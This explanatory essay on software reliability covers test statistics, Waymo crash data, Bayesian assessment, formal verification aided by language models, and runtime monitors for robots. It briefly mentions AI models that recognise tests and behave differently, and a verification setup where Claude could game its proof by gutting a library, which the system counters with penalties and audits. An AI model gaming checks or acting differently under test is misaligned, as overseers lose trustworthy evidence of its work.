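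The robotaxi company Waymo has driven almost exactly that far. Its figures for Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area add up to 271 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 rate, about three people would have died over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely support the claim that the cars are no worse than average.

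Less severe crashes are more common, so they allow firmer conclusions. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 82% fewer that caused any injury.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles and roughly 222 billion human-driven miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, and counted crashes serious enough to report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives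 the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The counts in the table follow from these published figures. The intervals treat crashes as independent and the human rate as exact.

| Crashes compared | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's data) | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
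| Airbag deployed (Waymo's data) | 78 | 435 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Any injury (Waymo's data) | 185 | 1,026 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| Reportable to police (IIHS) | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60% to 76% |

These intervals account only for chance, and critics have focused on another source of error, a poorly chosen human benchmark. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data are easy to get for human drivers but much harder to sort through for driverless cars. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see limits in the data because the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, and because catastrophic crashes are so rare.

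The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to cancel an 82% reduction, so Waymo's cars have very likely had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these cities. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The results also may not carry over to other places. According to Benzinga, Austin was the only city in the IIHS study where Waymo's cars crashed more often than human drivers.

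### What breaks the calculation

A long run of passes supports a weaker claim than the 3/p bound suggests if the tests differ from real use. Suppose one approach in 50 is on wet concrete, where the robot fails once in 20 attempts. Overall, it fails once in 1,000 approaches. Testers who work only on dry days never see a failure, and after 30,000 passes they claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, less than a tenth of the true rate. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability depends on both the product and its environment, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. Some AI models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

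Runs can also depend on one another. A thousand approaches to the same crate, from the same spot and in the same light, add little evidence to the first. Salako and Zhao explain that the inputs that trigger a fault often lie close together, so a system that receives inputs from such a region may fail several times in a row. A long series of passes may mean only that the tests didn't include inputs from that region.

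When software changes, the old results may no longer count. Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to the harm that a bad repair might do, and no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time again. This rule would be impossible to apply to driverless cars, which collect their miles over years and many software versions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, mention newer methods that carry over some evidence from before a change, but these methods assume that the change was an improvement, which somebody has to justify.

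Finally, the oracle may miss failures. If the camera that films the robot's bumper catches only half the collisions, testers need 6/p runs instead of 3/p. If it never catches light touches at low speed, no number of runs will reveal those failures.

Doubts like these can make passing tests lower an assessor's confidence. Salako and Zhao imagine an assessor who is 75% confident that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 100,000 and who needs to be confident that it fails on at most one in 10,000. Each pass increases that confidence if the assessor is sure that the test runs are independent, but if the assessor allows some chance that they are not, confidence rises at first and eventually falls. After enough passes, the assessor has to take seriously that the tests may be too easy or that the oracle may be missing failures. In some cases, a record with a few failures supports more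 confidence than a perfect one, because it shows that the tests can produce failures and that the oracle can detect them.

### How a proof enters the calculation

Littlewood and Strigini's formula describes an observer who knows nothing about the system except its test record. An assessor who has also read a proof of the braking rule knows more. Suppose that this assessor gives a probability of 0.5 that the system has no faults at all, and assumes that a faulty system would fail with probability 10⁻⁴ per run. A fault-free system passes every test, and a faulty one passes 10,000 tests with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is fault-free after 10,000 passes is

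0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.368) ≈ 0.73.

After 30,000 passes, it is about 0.95.

The proof matters most for long-term predictions. A fault-free system never fails, so after 10,000 passes the assessor puts the probability that the next million runs will all pass at 0.73 or more. For the observer with no earlier opinion, that probability is about 0.01. Testing alone can support predictions over a period roughly as long as the tests, but a belief that the system is fault-free supports them over any period.

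However, the result depends on the assumed failure rate of a faulty system. If a faulty system failed once in a million runs, it would nearly always pass 10,000 tests too, and the assessor's belief would rise only from 0.5 to 0.5025.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors could justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method that doesn't require them to, which later papers call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵". Infinitely many sets of prior beliefs fit this statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the system after the tests.

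Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and let b be the larger value that the system must not exceed. In the worst case, a good system is only just as good as the statement says and fails with probability ε, which makes a long series of passes as unlikely as possible for a good system. A bad system fails with probability barely above b, which makes the same series as likely as possible for a bad one. After n passes, the confidence that the failure probability is within b is then

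θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With ε = 10⁻⁵ and b = 10⁻⁴, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 passes. Starting from 75% takes about 20,500 passes, and starting from 50% takes about 32,700, slightly more than the 30,000 that the 3/p bound requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that an assessor with high initial confidence could use this method to reduce road testing for driverless cars to a feasible amount.

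The method does not protect an assessor from poor records. Salako and Muhammad apply it to a vehicle's safety monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real one. As long as it has no failures, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes these two types. After one failure, an assessor whose log records only that the monitor failed can regain 95% confidence with enough further passes, but an assessor with the same prior beliefs and a log that identifies the type of failure may never regain it.

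This happens because those beliefs allow for an acceptable monitor that practically never fails in the observed way, so on the most pessimistic reading, the failure must have come from an unacceptable one. The assessor with the vaguer log therefore ends up more optimistic, even though the method is meant to be cautious. The required number of passes becomes finite if the assessor can also justify a minimum rate for each type of failure.

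### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Designers often reduce risk by adding a second, different system that can also bring the machine to a safe state. But if two programs each fail on one demand in 1,000, they will usually fail together more often than once in a million demands, because demands that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

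Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, identified a case in which assessors can multiply probabilities. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody expected it to be free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no faults.

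Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, since a perfect B handles every demand. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. Once p_A and p_B are given, learning that B is imperfect tells an assessor nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two events are therefore independent, and

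P(both channels fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and the same doubt may affect both estimates. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the developers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such doubts into one number C, the probability of a cause that defeats both channels, and obtain the bound

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

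where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving either channel further could at best halve it, because C contributes half of the total.

The robot could have a complex planner that fails to stop in one approach in 1,000, and a small, proven braking program with a 1% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these gives one collision in 100,000 approaches. But suppose that both programs rely on the same range sensor, and that one approach in 10,000 is towards a glass door that the sensor cannot detect. C is then at least 10⁻⁴, ten times that product. A better proof would achieve almost nothing, so the owner should buy a second type of sensor instead.

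### Where the prior comes from

For these calculations, somebody must justify a figure such as "a 1% chance of being imperfect". Littlewood and Rushby find values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple channel with thorough formal verification. The assessor should consider how much the verification left out, how complex the design is, and how far to trust the tools. Littlewood and Rushby also admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

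The record of earlier products is one possible source of evidence. If an assessor knows only that a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A 1% chance of imperfection would therefore require 98 earlier successes. Each of those products would have to be similar to the new one and to have run for long enough to show that it had no critical faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought that most methods had little evidence of this kind.

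Formal verification does not yet have such a record either. Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems and found bugs in all of them. With none of the three free of bugs, the same reasoning gives a probability of 1/5 that the next system will be. This is probably too low for a braking program, which is far simpler. Littlewood and Rushby's "perfection" also excludes only critical failures, so many of those bugs might not count against it. But most of the bugs were in the unproved code around the proved part, and a braking program also has such code, to read the sensor and operate the brakes.

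The missing probabilities have to come from expert judgement, and Salako and Muhammad describe formal procedures for obtaining them. These procedures make the judgement open to inspection and less prone to bias, but they do not uncover a single correct value. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation with other defensible values. For the two-channel robot, increasing the chance of imperfection from 1% to 20% raises the product from one collision in 100,000 approaches to one in 5,000.

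Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the rest of the system so that safety does not depend on an extreme claim about the software's reliability. They cite guidance for British nuclear plants under which assessors never assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so a plant that needs a lower risk must also have separate safety mechanisms. A soft bumper and a low top speed can likewise make a robot's safety less dependent on its software, because they make a missed stop much less likely to injure anyone.

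## Turning tests into proofs and checking proofs with tests

Engineers who both test and prove the same software can compare what each method finds. Verification exposed 144 of the 160 known defects in seL4's C code, but this isn't a fair comparison of proof with testing, because the students who found some of the other 16 were using the kernel, not trying to break it. A fuzzer run for a month would probably have caught some of the typing mistakes among the 144.

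In 2017, Dirk Beyer and Thomas Lemberger made a fairer comparison by running six test generators and four model checkers on the same 5,693 C programs. The model checkers found substantially more bugs and took less time. But the programs came from a collection that developers of verification tools use in their competitions, so model checkers may do worse on ordinary software.

All ten tools needed a condition to check, but some bugs break only unwritten rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes four ways of using language models to find these logic bugs, which seldom cause a crash or any other failure that an automatic tool would notice. The simplest way worked best. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, the two best methods were code review, in which the model reads the source code for flaws,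 and informal proof, in which the model argues that the program is correct and treats every failure of the argument as a possible bug.

An informal proof establishes little because no program checks it, but a failed attempt at one can be very useful. The compiler for the programming language Rust is supposed to ensure that code without the keyword "unsafe" never accesses invalid memory. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude try to prove this, Claude produced dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it, because of a fault that had been in the compiler for more than seven years.

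Tolmach and Klaus describe a similar case, in which an Anthropic engineer used a couple of short prompts to have a model formalise one of the company's software kits, and this led to 16 sets of corrections. They think formalisation works well for finding bugs because it forces people and models to reason explicitly about behaviour and assumptions.

### A question that ends in a test or a proof

A failed proof helps most when it comes with an input an engineer can run. The model checker that searched the robot's decision logic printed a path that starts six cells away and ends in a collision. An engineer can turn this path into a test by placing the robot three metres from a foam block and sending the same speed requests. If the robot hits the block, the fault is real. If it stops, the model allows behaviour the robot doesn't have, and the collision was a false alarm. Either way, the test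 is worth keeping because it will fail if a later change makes the robot hit the block.

Symbolic execution produces such tests directly from code. Let P be the conditions that the engine records along a path, and C the condition that must hold at the end of it. The constraint solver looks for values that satisfy

P ∧ ¬C.

If the solver finds values, they are a failing test. If it reports that none exist, no run along that path can violate C.

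The faulty braking code that passed two tests with full coverage accelerates whenever the obstacle is farther away than the braking distance. For the path on which it accelerates, the two parts of the query are

P: d > v²/(2b)

¬C: d ≤ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With the example robot's brakes, acceleration and cycle time, one solution is v = 1 m/s and d = 0.6 m. On a real floor, the robot would accelerate for one cycle, brake too late and hit the obstacle at about 0.33 m/s. If the programmer corrects the code to test the full distance, P becomes the same as C, so P ∧ ¬C is a contradiction. The solver then finds no solution, and this result holds for every speed and distance on that path.

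Somebody still had to supply C, and here it came from the deductive proof.

Recent work on Linux uses the same query to remove false alarms. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel through a facility called eBPF, and a static analyser, the eBPF verifier, checks each program first. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, describe a safe program that the analyser rejects. It writes two records one after the other into a buffer of 800 bytes. The first takes u bytes, and the program allows the second at most 800 − u, so the second ends at byte u + (800 − u) = 800 at the latest. The analyser tracks only an interval for each value. It computes

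[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]

and warns that the program may write past the end of the buffer. This is the same loss of precision that made x − x range from −10 to 10.

Two research projects, BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF, added another step for such cases. When the analyser can't show that an operation is safe, symbolic execution builds the formula P ∧ ¬C from the instructions that affect it. In this example, the formula is satisfiable only if some u between 0 and 800 makes u + (800 − u) > 800. A solver outside the kernel finds that no such u exists and writes a 33-step proof as a certificate. A small checker inside the kernel verifies each step, and the kernel accepts the program if all of them are correct. This lets the kernel load thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

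### From a fuzz harness to a theorem

Many open-source libraries already have fuzz harnesses because OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes such software continuously, requires one for each project. A harness contains most of what is needed to state a theorem, since it sets how the library is called, allows any input and counts a crash as a failure. A fuzzer tries as many inputs as it can, while a proof would have to cover them all.

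Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a system that attempts such proofs. Anthropic built it with Theorem, a company that works on formal verification, and they call it OSS-Verify. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how it works:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into one executable for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple set of instructions. The compiler also adds checks, called sanitizers, that turn an invalid memory access or an undefined operation into a crash.
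2. A program combines the executable with formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux processes, and generates the theorem that the executable never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a genuine bug, it corrects the library. The program generates a new theorem for the corrected executable, and Claude has to prove that one.

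The last step lets Claude cheat by removing what the library does, since a library that does nothing never crashes. OSS-Verify therefore penalises corrections, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a correction affects, and logs every correction for an audit.

The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes, which no amount of fuzzing could do, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. For each one, the program must finish normally, with no invalid memory access and no failed assertion, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program in memory.

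Anthropic and Theorem applied the system to 239 harnesses from 123 libraries. Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that had gone undetected for years. Some appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long, which fuzzing is unlikely to try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library that reads XML files. It reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for an executable of 18,000 instructions, which is three times the length of the whole seL4 proof.

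"Never crashes" is a weak specification for many purposes. If the yard robot's engineers put its radio decoder through OSS-Verify, the resulting theorem would guarantee that no message can crash the decoder. That is useful if strangers can send it messages, but the decoder could still read "stop" as "go". Some harnesses contain assertions, which make the specification stronger. For example, a harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and crash if this differs from the original. A proof that this harness never crashes also shows that compression loses nothing. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published definition of its data format. That is a much stronger result, but it required someone to write the definition first.

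The proofs also apply only to the executables that OSS-Verify built. Most people run a different build, without the sanitizers and for another kind of processor, so the proofs hold for their build only if the compilers treat the source code the same way. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports progress on this problem. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 produced a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process on x86, the processor family in most servers and desktop computers. x86 instructions are notably harder to model than those of RISC-V.

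OSS-Verify is also limited to single-threaded programs, as is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, another system for proving properties of machine code. Neither can verify the software of a robot that reads its sensors in one thread while it plans in another. Lim and colleagues say OSS-Verify could also be improved by lowering the cost of having a model write each proof and by adding a way to reuse proofs about components that several libraries share.

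### The bug on the second read

Lim and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that a proof about a fuzz harness covers only the library calls that the harness makes. People write a harness to push random bytes through a library quickly, and it usually makes one fixed series of calls, while other programs might use the library differently.

The example is a small library that reads data from a stream. A program opens the stream, reads it in pieces and closes it. The library keeps track of the current position and is supposed to shorten any request that goes past the end. By mistake, it shortens these requests to the total length of the stream instead of the length that remains.

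The fuzz harness opens a stream, requests 64 bytes once and closes it. On this first read the position is 0, so the total length and the remaining length are equal and the mistake has no effect. OSS-Verify can prove that the harness does not crash on any input below 64 megabytes. Suppose another program opens a 64-byte stream and requests 40 bytes twice. The second read starts at byte 40, where 24 bytes remain. The library compares the request with 64, leaves it at 40 and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data. Programs normally use such a library to read in pieces, so the library is unsafe even though the proof about the harness is correct.

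Calling the functions in random order wouldn't solve the problem. If a program reads from a stream that it never opened, the crash is the program's fault, and a theorem that forbids such crashes would be false for a perfectly good library. The proof has to cover every legal series of calls and no others. Lim and colleagues write the rules about order in temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. The rule for reading is

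(¬read W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open)).

W means "until, if ever", G means "always" and X means "from the next call on". In words, a program may not read before it first opens the stream, and after closing the stream, it may not read until it reopens it.

AI agents use such rules to build what Lim and colleagues call a verification harness. It takes the fuzzer's bytes in pairs. One byte determines whether the next call will be an open, a read or a close, and the other sets a length. The harness tracks whether a stream is open and skips any call that would break a rule. Every input therefore represents a program that uses the library properly, and a proof about all inputs covers many such programs. In the example, one input crashes the harness by making it request 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, so the library has to be fixed before anyone can prove that the harness never crashes.

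Lim and colleagues built verification harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose OSS-Verify proofs are public. On average, the original fuzz harnesses used 22.1% of each library's functions and the new ones use 89.3%. For cJSON, which reads the JSON data format, the share rose from 6.5% to 100%. These percentages are only a rough measure of what a proof would cover, because they don't account for the order in which a harness calls functions or the values it passes. Still, the existing theorems don't cover most of the functions in these libraries.

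A verification harness is itself a specification, and it can be incomplete. The harness that Lim and colleagues print for the stream library sets the stream length with a single byte, so no stream is longer than 255 bytes. It never requests more than 63 bytes, which excludes the 64-byte read in the original fuzz harness. It also never has two streams open at once, although they count that as a legal use. An engineer who noticed these limits could easily remove them from a 50-line illustration. Lim and colleagues left out two cryptographic libraries with more than 2,000 functions each because nobody could properly review a harness that size.

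They have not proved the new harnesses either, but released them as challenges for others. In a fuzz harness, each run makes a few known calls and starts from a fresh state, so a prover can follow them one by one. A verification harness may make any number of calls, and each begins in whatever state the earlier ones left. The prover needs an invariant, as it did for the robot. Here it is

position ≤ length.

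The invariant holds when a program opens a stream, because the position is 0. A correct read moves the position forward by at most the number of bytes that remain, so the invariant still holds. The faulty read moves it from 40 to 80 in a stream of 64 bytes, so the proof fails at that step. Proofs about real libraries need invariants about linked structures in memory and about which part of the program may free them, and OSS-Verify would have to prove these invariants for compiled machine code.

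Meanwhile, testers can run the verification harnesses with an ordinary fuzzer. Lim and colleagues tried this and found new bugs.

### Comparing real runs with the model

OSS-Verify analyzes machine code, so it needs no separate model of the program. Analyzing machine code is still impractical for software that runs on several machines at once, so engineers instead prove properties of a simplified model or model-check it. The result applies to the real system only if the model allows everything the system does (R ⊆ M).

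Trace validation tests this link. Engineers make the program log its important steps, run it, and use a tool to check whether the model allows an execution that matches the log. If it doesn't, either the program or the model is wrong, and the engineers then have to find out which.

The yard robot's model assumes that the brakes produce a deceleration of at least 1 m/s². Suppose the robot brakes for a crate on wet concrete, and its log gives speeds of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90 m/s at intervals of 0.1 seconds. The deceleration is only 0.5 m/s², below the model's minimum. The robot may have started braking early and stopped well short of the crate, so a tester who only looks for collisions would count the run as a pass. Trace validation would still reveal that the proof's braking assumption is false.

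In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) used the method on a Microsoft platform for cloud services. The framework keeps copies of a transaction log on several servers, and one service built on it stores records that nobody should be able to alter. The framework had 63,000 lines of C++, and its developers merged an average of 16 changes a week. A complete proof would have required a large initial investment, and they didn't want to rewrite the code to suit it.

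The servers agree on the log through a protocol based on Raft, in which they elect a leader that sends new entries to the others. Researchers had studied Raft thoroughly, but the framework's developers had changed it. In Raft, for instance, the leader waits for a server to confirm an entry before updating its record of what to send next. In the framework, the leader updates the record as soon as it sends the entry. This is faster, but the leader may have to go back if the server rejects the entry. The changes look small individually, but together they made a new protocol that nobody had proved correct.

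Howard and colleagues adapted an existing specification of Raft to their protocol. The specification was written in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its initial states and the steps it may take. A model checker searched the model for violations, and trace validation compared the model with runs of the C++ program. The team found six subtle bugs in the design and the implementation before any affected a live service, although the developers had already been testing the code by ordinary means. Both checks now run automatically as the code changes. This matters because an unused model soon stops matching its program. The Etcd database's repository, for example, contains a TLA+ model that was meant for trace validation and is now out of date.

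Antithesis's *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) adds a proof to this combination. Antithesis sells the testing service it used here, so it has an interest in the result. Its engineers worked on two widely used Raft libraries, one from etcd and one from the software company HashiCorp. Claude Fable 5.2 derived TLA+ models from the code, and people decided which features to include and reviewed the safety properties. The engineers then alternated between model checking, tests with trace validation, and proof attempts. Each activity exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the model. They stopped when they had a complete proof and every test run fitted the model.

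The proofs show, among other things, that the servers never have two leaders in the same term, that a new leader has every entry the servers had already agreed on, and that no two servers apply different entries at the same place in the log. The original Raft protocol makes the same guarantees, but these proofs cover the two libraries' designs, which include features such as snapshots that the core protocol leaves out. The proofs apply to the designs with Antithesis's fixes and workarounds, so they don't cover a copy of either library without them.

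Only tests link these proofs to the running code. The theorem covers every execution of the model, but the 3/p bound still limits any claim about how rarely the real program departs from the model. Trace validation also needs a model that follows the program closely enough to match its logs, while a proof is easier if the model leaves details out. The Specula project had published models of both libraries for trace validation, but a public ranking of proof attempts still listed them as unsolved on 20 November 2026.

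Some teams close the gap between model and code with a second proof. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers checked the rules a blockchain would use to make sure its users can pay their fees. They started modelling the design in Rocq when it existed only as a document, and within a few weeks they found a bug. No test could have found it, because there was no program to run. Later they proved that the C++ function for these rules is equivalent to the model. This is practical for one function but much harder for a whole distributed system.

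### Testing the copy before proving anything

A model can also serve as an oracle. If it is executable, testers can run it and the program on the same random inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus think this makes formal models worth having even for teams that never finish a proof.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) required such comparisons before starting a proof. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code, and the Python language has no precise definition apart from what CPython does. AI agents copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line, including the way C's unsigned numbers wrap around to 0 when they grow too large. They ran each copy and the original on tens of thousands of inputs. They tried to prove things about the copy only if the results agreed, and a separate agent then reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and the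 project has covered about 16% of CPython.

The work led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are minor, but about 55 can crash CPython or corrupt its memory when somebody runs ordinary Python code. An agent finds such bugs when it tries to prove that a function behaves sensibly in every case and can't. Comparing the copy with the original can't find them, because a faithful copy has them too, but it makes it likely that a bug in the copy is also a bug in CPython. The comparison is weakest in rare situations, such as when an object alters a dictionary while CPython is searching it, and Andrews and Zhang expect most bugs to be there.

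### Fuzzing what the proof takes for granted

The checker that reads certificates inside the Linux kernel has to withstand attack, because anyone who can load a program can also write a false certificate. If the checker accepts it, an unsafe program runs with the kernel's full privileges. The checker in BCF had about 5,000 lines of C and no proof of correctness. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while writing a formal description. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, some steps accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied, and some errors let the checker read or write outside its own memory. The team forged certificates that made the kernel accept unsafe programs.

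They replaced it with Keel, a checker that they proved correct in Lean. They first wrote it as a mathematical function and proved that it accepts a certificate only if P ∧ ¬C has no solution. Then they wrote a version in a small subset of C and proved that it computes the same function, frees all the memory it allocates, and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input.

Cai and colleagues list the parts that the proof assumes are correct, including the program that prints the C code, the C compiler and their description of the kernel's own functions. Tests on the compiled checker exercise those parts too. The team ran the checker on 1,891 certificates from earlier work and on 64 million from a differential fuzzer, which feeds the same random inputs to different implementations and compares the results. Of the 1,891, the new checker accepted every certificate that the old one accepted,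 and 16 valid ones that the old one had rejected. It also rejected the forged certificates.

Cai and colleagues proved nothing about how many valid certificates Keel accepts, so only its results on real certificates show that it is useful. The tests on 64 million random certificates don't show how often Keel would fail in use, because the 3/p bound needs tests that resemble real use, and attackers choose their certificates carefully.

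Other verified programs have failed in parts their proofs didn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, which the proof had assumed was correct. Keel avoids this risk because its C version runs without Lean's runtime.

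But Keel also relies on the eBPF verifier, which decides when a program needs a certificate and builds the condition that the certificate must refute. Faisal reports that Claude found more than 100 flaws in that verifier. If a flaw makes the verifier build the wrong condition or overlook an unsafe operation, the kernel can accept a dangerous program even if Keel checks every certificate correctly.

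## Monitoring a running robot and switching to a proved fallback

The braking proof assumes that nothing approaches the robot faster than 1.5 m/s. Nobody can check this in advance, because it depends on how people will move in the yard. But a program on the robot can measure how fast they approach and apply the brakes when someone exceeds 1.5 m/s.

A monitor is a program that checks one execution against a formal specification, either as it happens or later from a log. This is called runtime verification. Monitoring alone only detects violations, but a monitor that can switch to a proved fallback controller can also prevent them, even when the software that normally drives the robot is unproved.

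### From a requirement to a verdict

Engineers first write the requirement in a temporal logic, usually linear temporal logic (LTL). Suppose that once the range sensor reports an obstacle nearby, the robot must not accelerate until the sensor reports a clear path. With G for "always" and W for "until, if ever", this is

G(near → (¬accelerate W clear)).

A tool then turns the formula into an automaton, which has a fixed set of states and may change state at each event. Three states are enough here:

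| State | Event "near" | Event "clear" | Event "accelerate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Go to Blocked | Stay | Stay |
| Blocked | Stay | Go to Free | Go to Violated |
| Violated | Stay | Stay | Stay |

Next, the engineers instrument the robot, which means adding code that sends the monitor an event whenever something relevant happens. The monitor starts in Free. After "accelerate, near, clear, accelerate", it is back in Free and has reported no violation. If "near, accelerate" comes next, it reaches Violated and reports a violation. Each event takes one look-up in the table, however long the robot has been running.

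To monitor an arbitrary LTL formula, the tool builds one automaton for the formula and one for its negation, finds the states from which each automaton can still accept, and combines the two into a monitor. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) describes the steps. In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, according to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), but short requirements like this one usually give small automata.

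### Three verdicts

A monitor has to give a verdict on an unfinished run. Let u be the events so far and β any infinite continuation. The verdict is "satisfied" if uβ meets the requirement for every β, "violated" if uβ breaks it for every β, and "undecided" otherwise. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) explains that a monitor can return "satisfied" or "violated" only if no later event could change that verdict.

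| Requirement | When the verdict is "satisfied" | When the verdict is "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| The robot always stays clear of obstacles | Never | At the first contact |
| The robot eventually reaches the dock | On arrival | Never |
| The robot returns to the dock infinitely often | Never | Never |
| The robot reaches the dock within two minutes | On arrival in time | After two minutes without arrival |

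A finite run can show that an "always" property is false or that an "eventually" property is true, but not the opposite in either case. It can neither confirm nor refute a property that requires something to happen infinitely often. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. After any number of visits, the drone might never return or might keep returning forever.

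Some ordinary requirements have the same problem. "Every request to brake is eventually followed by a stop" combines "always" with "eventually", so its monitor would return "undecided" forever. Adding a deadline solves this, as with the dock.

A monitor may also lack the events it needs. If nothing on the robot reports whether the gripper is holding a box, no sequence of events can show that the box never fell. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for such cases, including "undefined" when no continuation of the sequence could reveal the answer.

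### Monitors for robots that use ROS

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is the standard software framework for robots. Caldas and colleagues describe a ROS system as a network of programs called nodes. Nodes send streams of messages on topics and make short requests through services. ROS 2, the current generation, also has actions for longer tasks. A client sends a goal, such as a destination, and a server accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result.

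ROSMonitoring, a tool for such robots, reroutes chosen messages through a monitor. The monitor turns each message into an event, sends it to a separate program that evaluates the requirement, and forwards the message only if the verdict allows it. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, extended the tool to actions and tried it on a simulated robot with wheels, an arm and a gripper. Standard packages controlled the driving and the arm separately, and neither took account of what the other was doing. The monitor enforced three rules:

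- The robot may start driving only if the arm is in one of two compact positions.
- The arm must reject new movements while the robot is driving.
- The gripper must reject requests to open while the robot is driving.

In one test, the robot picked up a box and began a five-metre drive. After two metres, a program sent a command to open the gripper. The robot dropped the box without the monitor, but with the monitor running, the gripper stayed closed and the robot kept driving. In another test, the monitor rejected an arm movement during a drive. These two scenarios show that the mechanism works, but they don't test the rules thoroughly.

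The rules have a gap. If the arm accepts a movement command just before a drive request arrives, its joints are still in the compact position, so the monitor allows the drive and the arm unfolds while the robot is driving. The first rule should also require that no arm movement is under way.

Blocking a message does not always prevent an action. The monitor can reject a goal before the server accepts it, but after that the monitor has to send the server a cancel request. If it only suppresses progress reports, the robot continues the action without the client seeing it.

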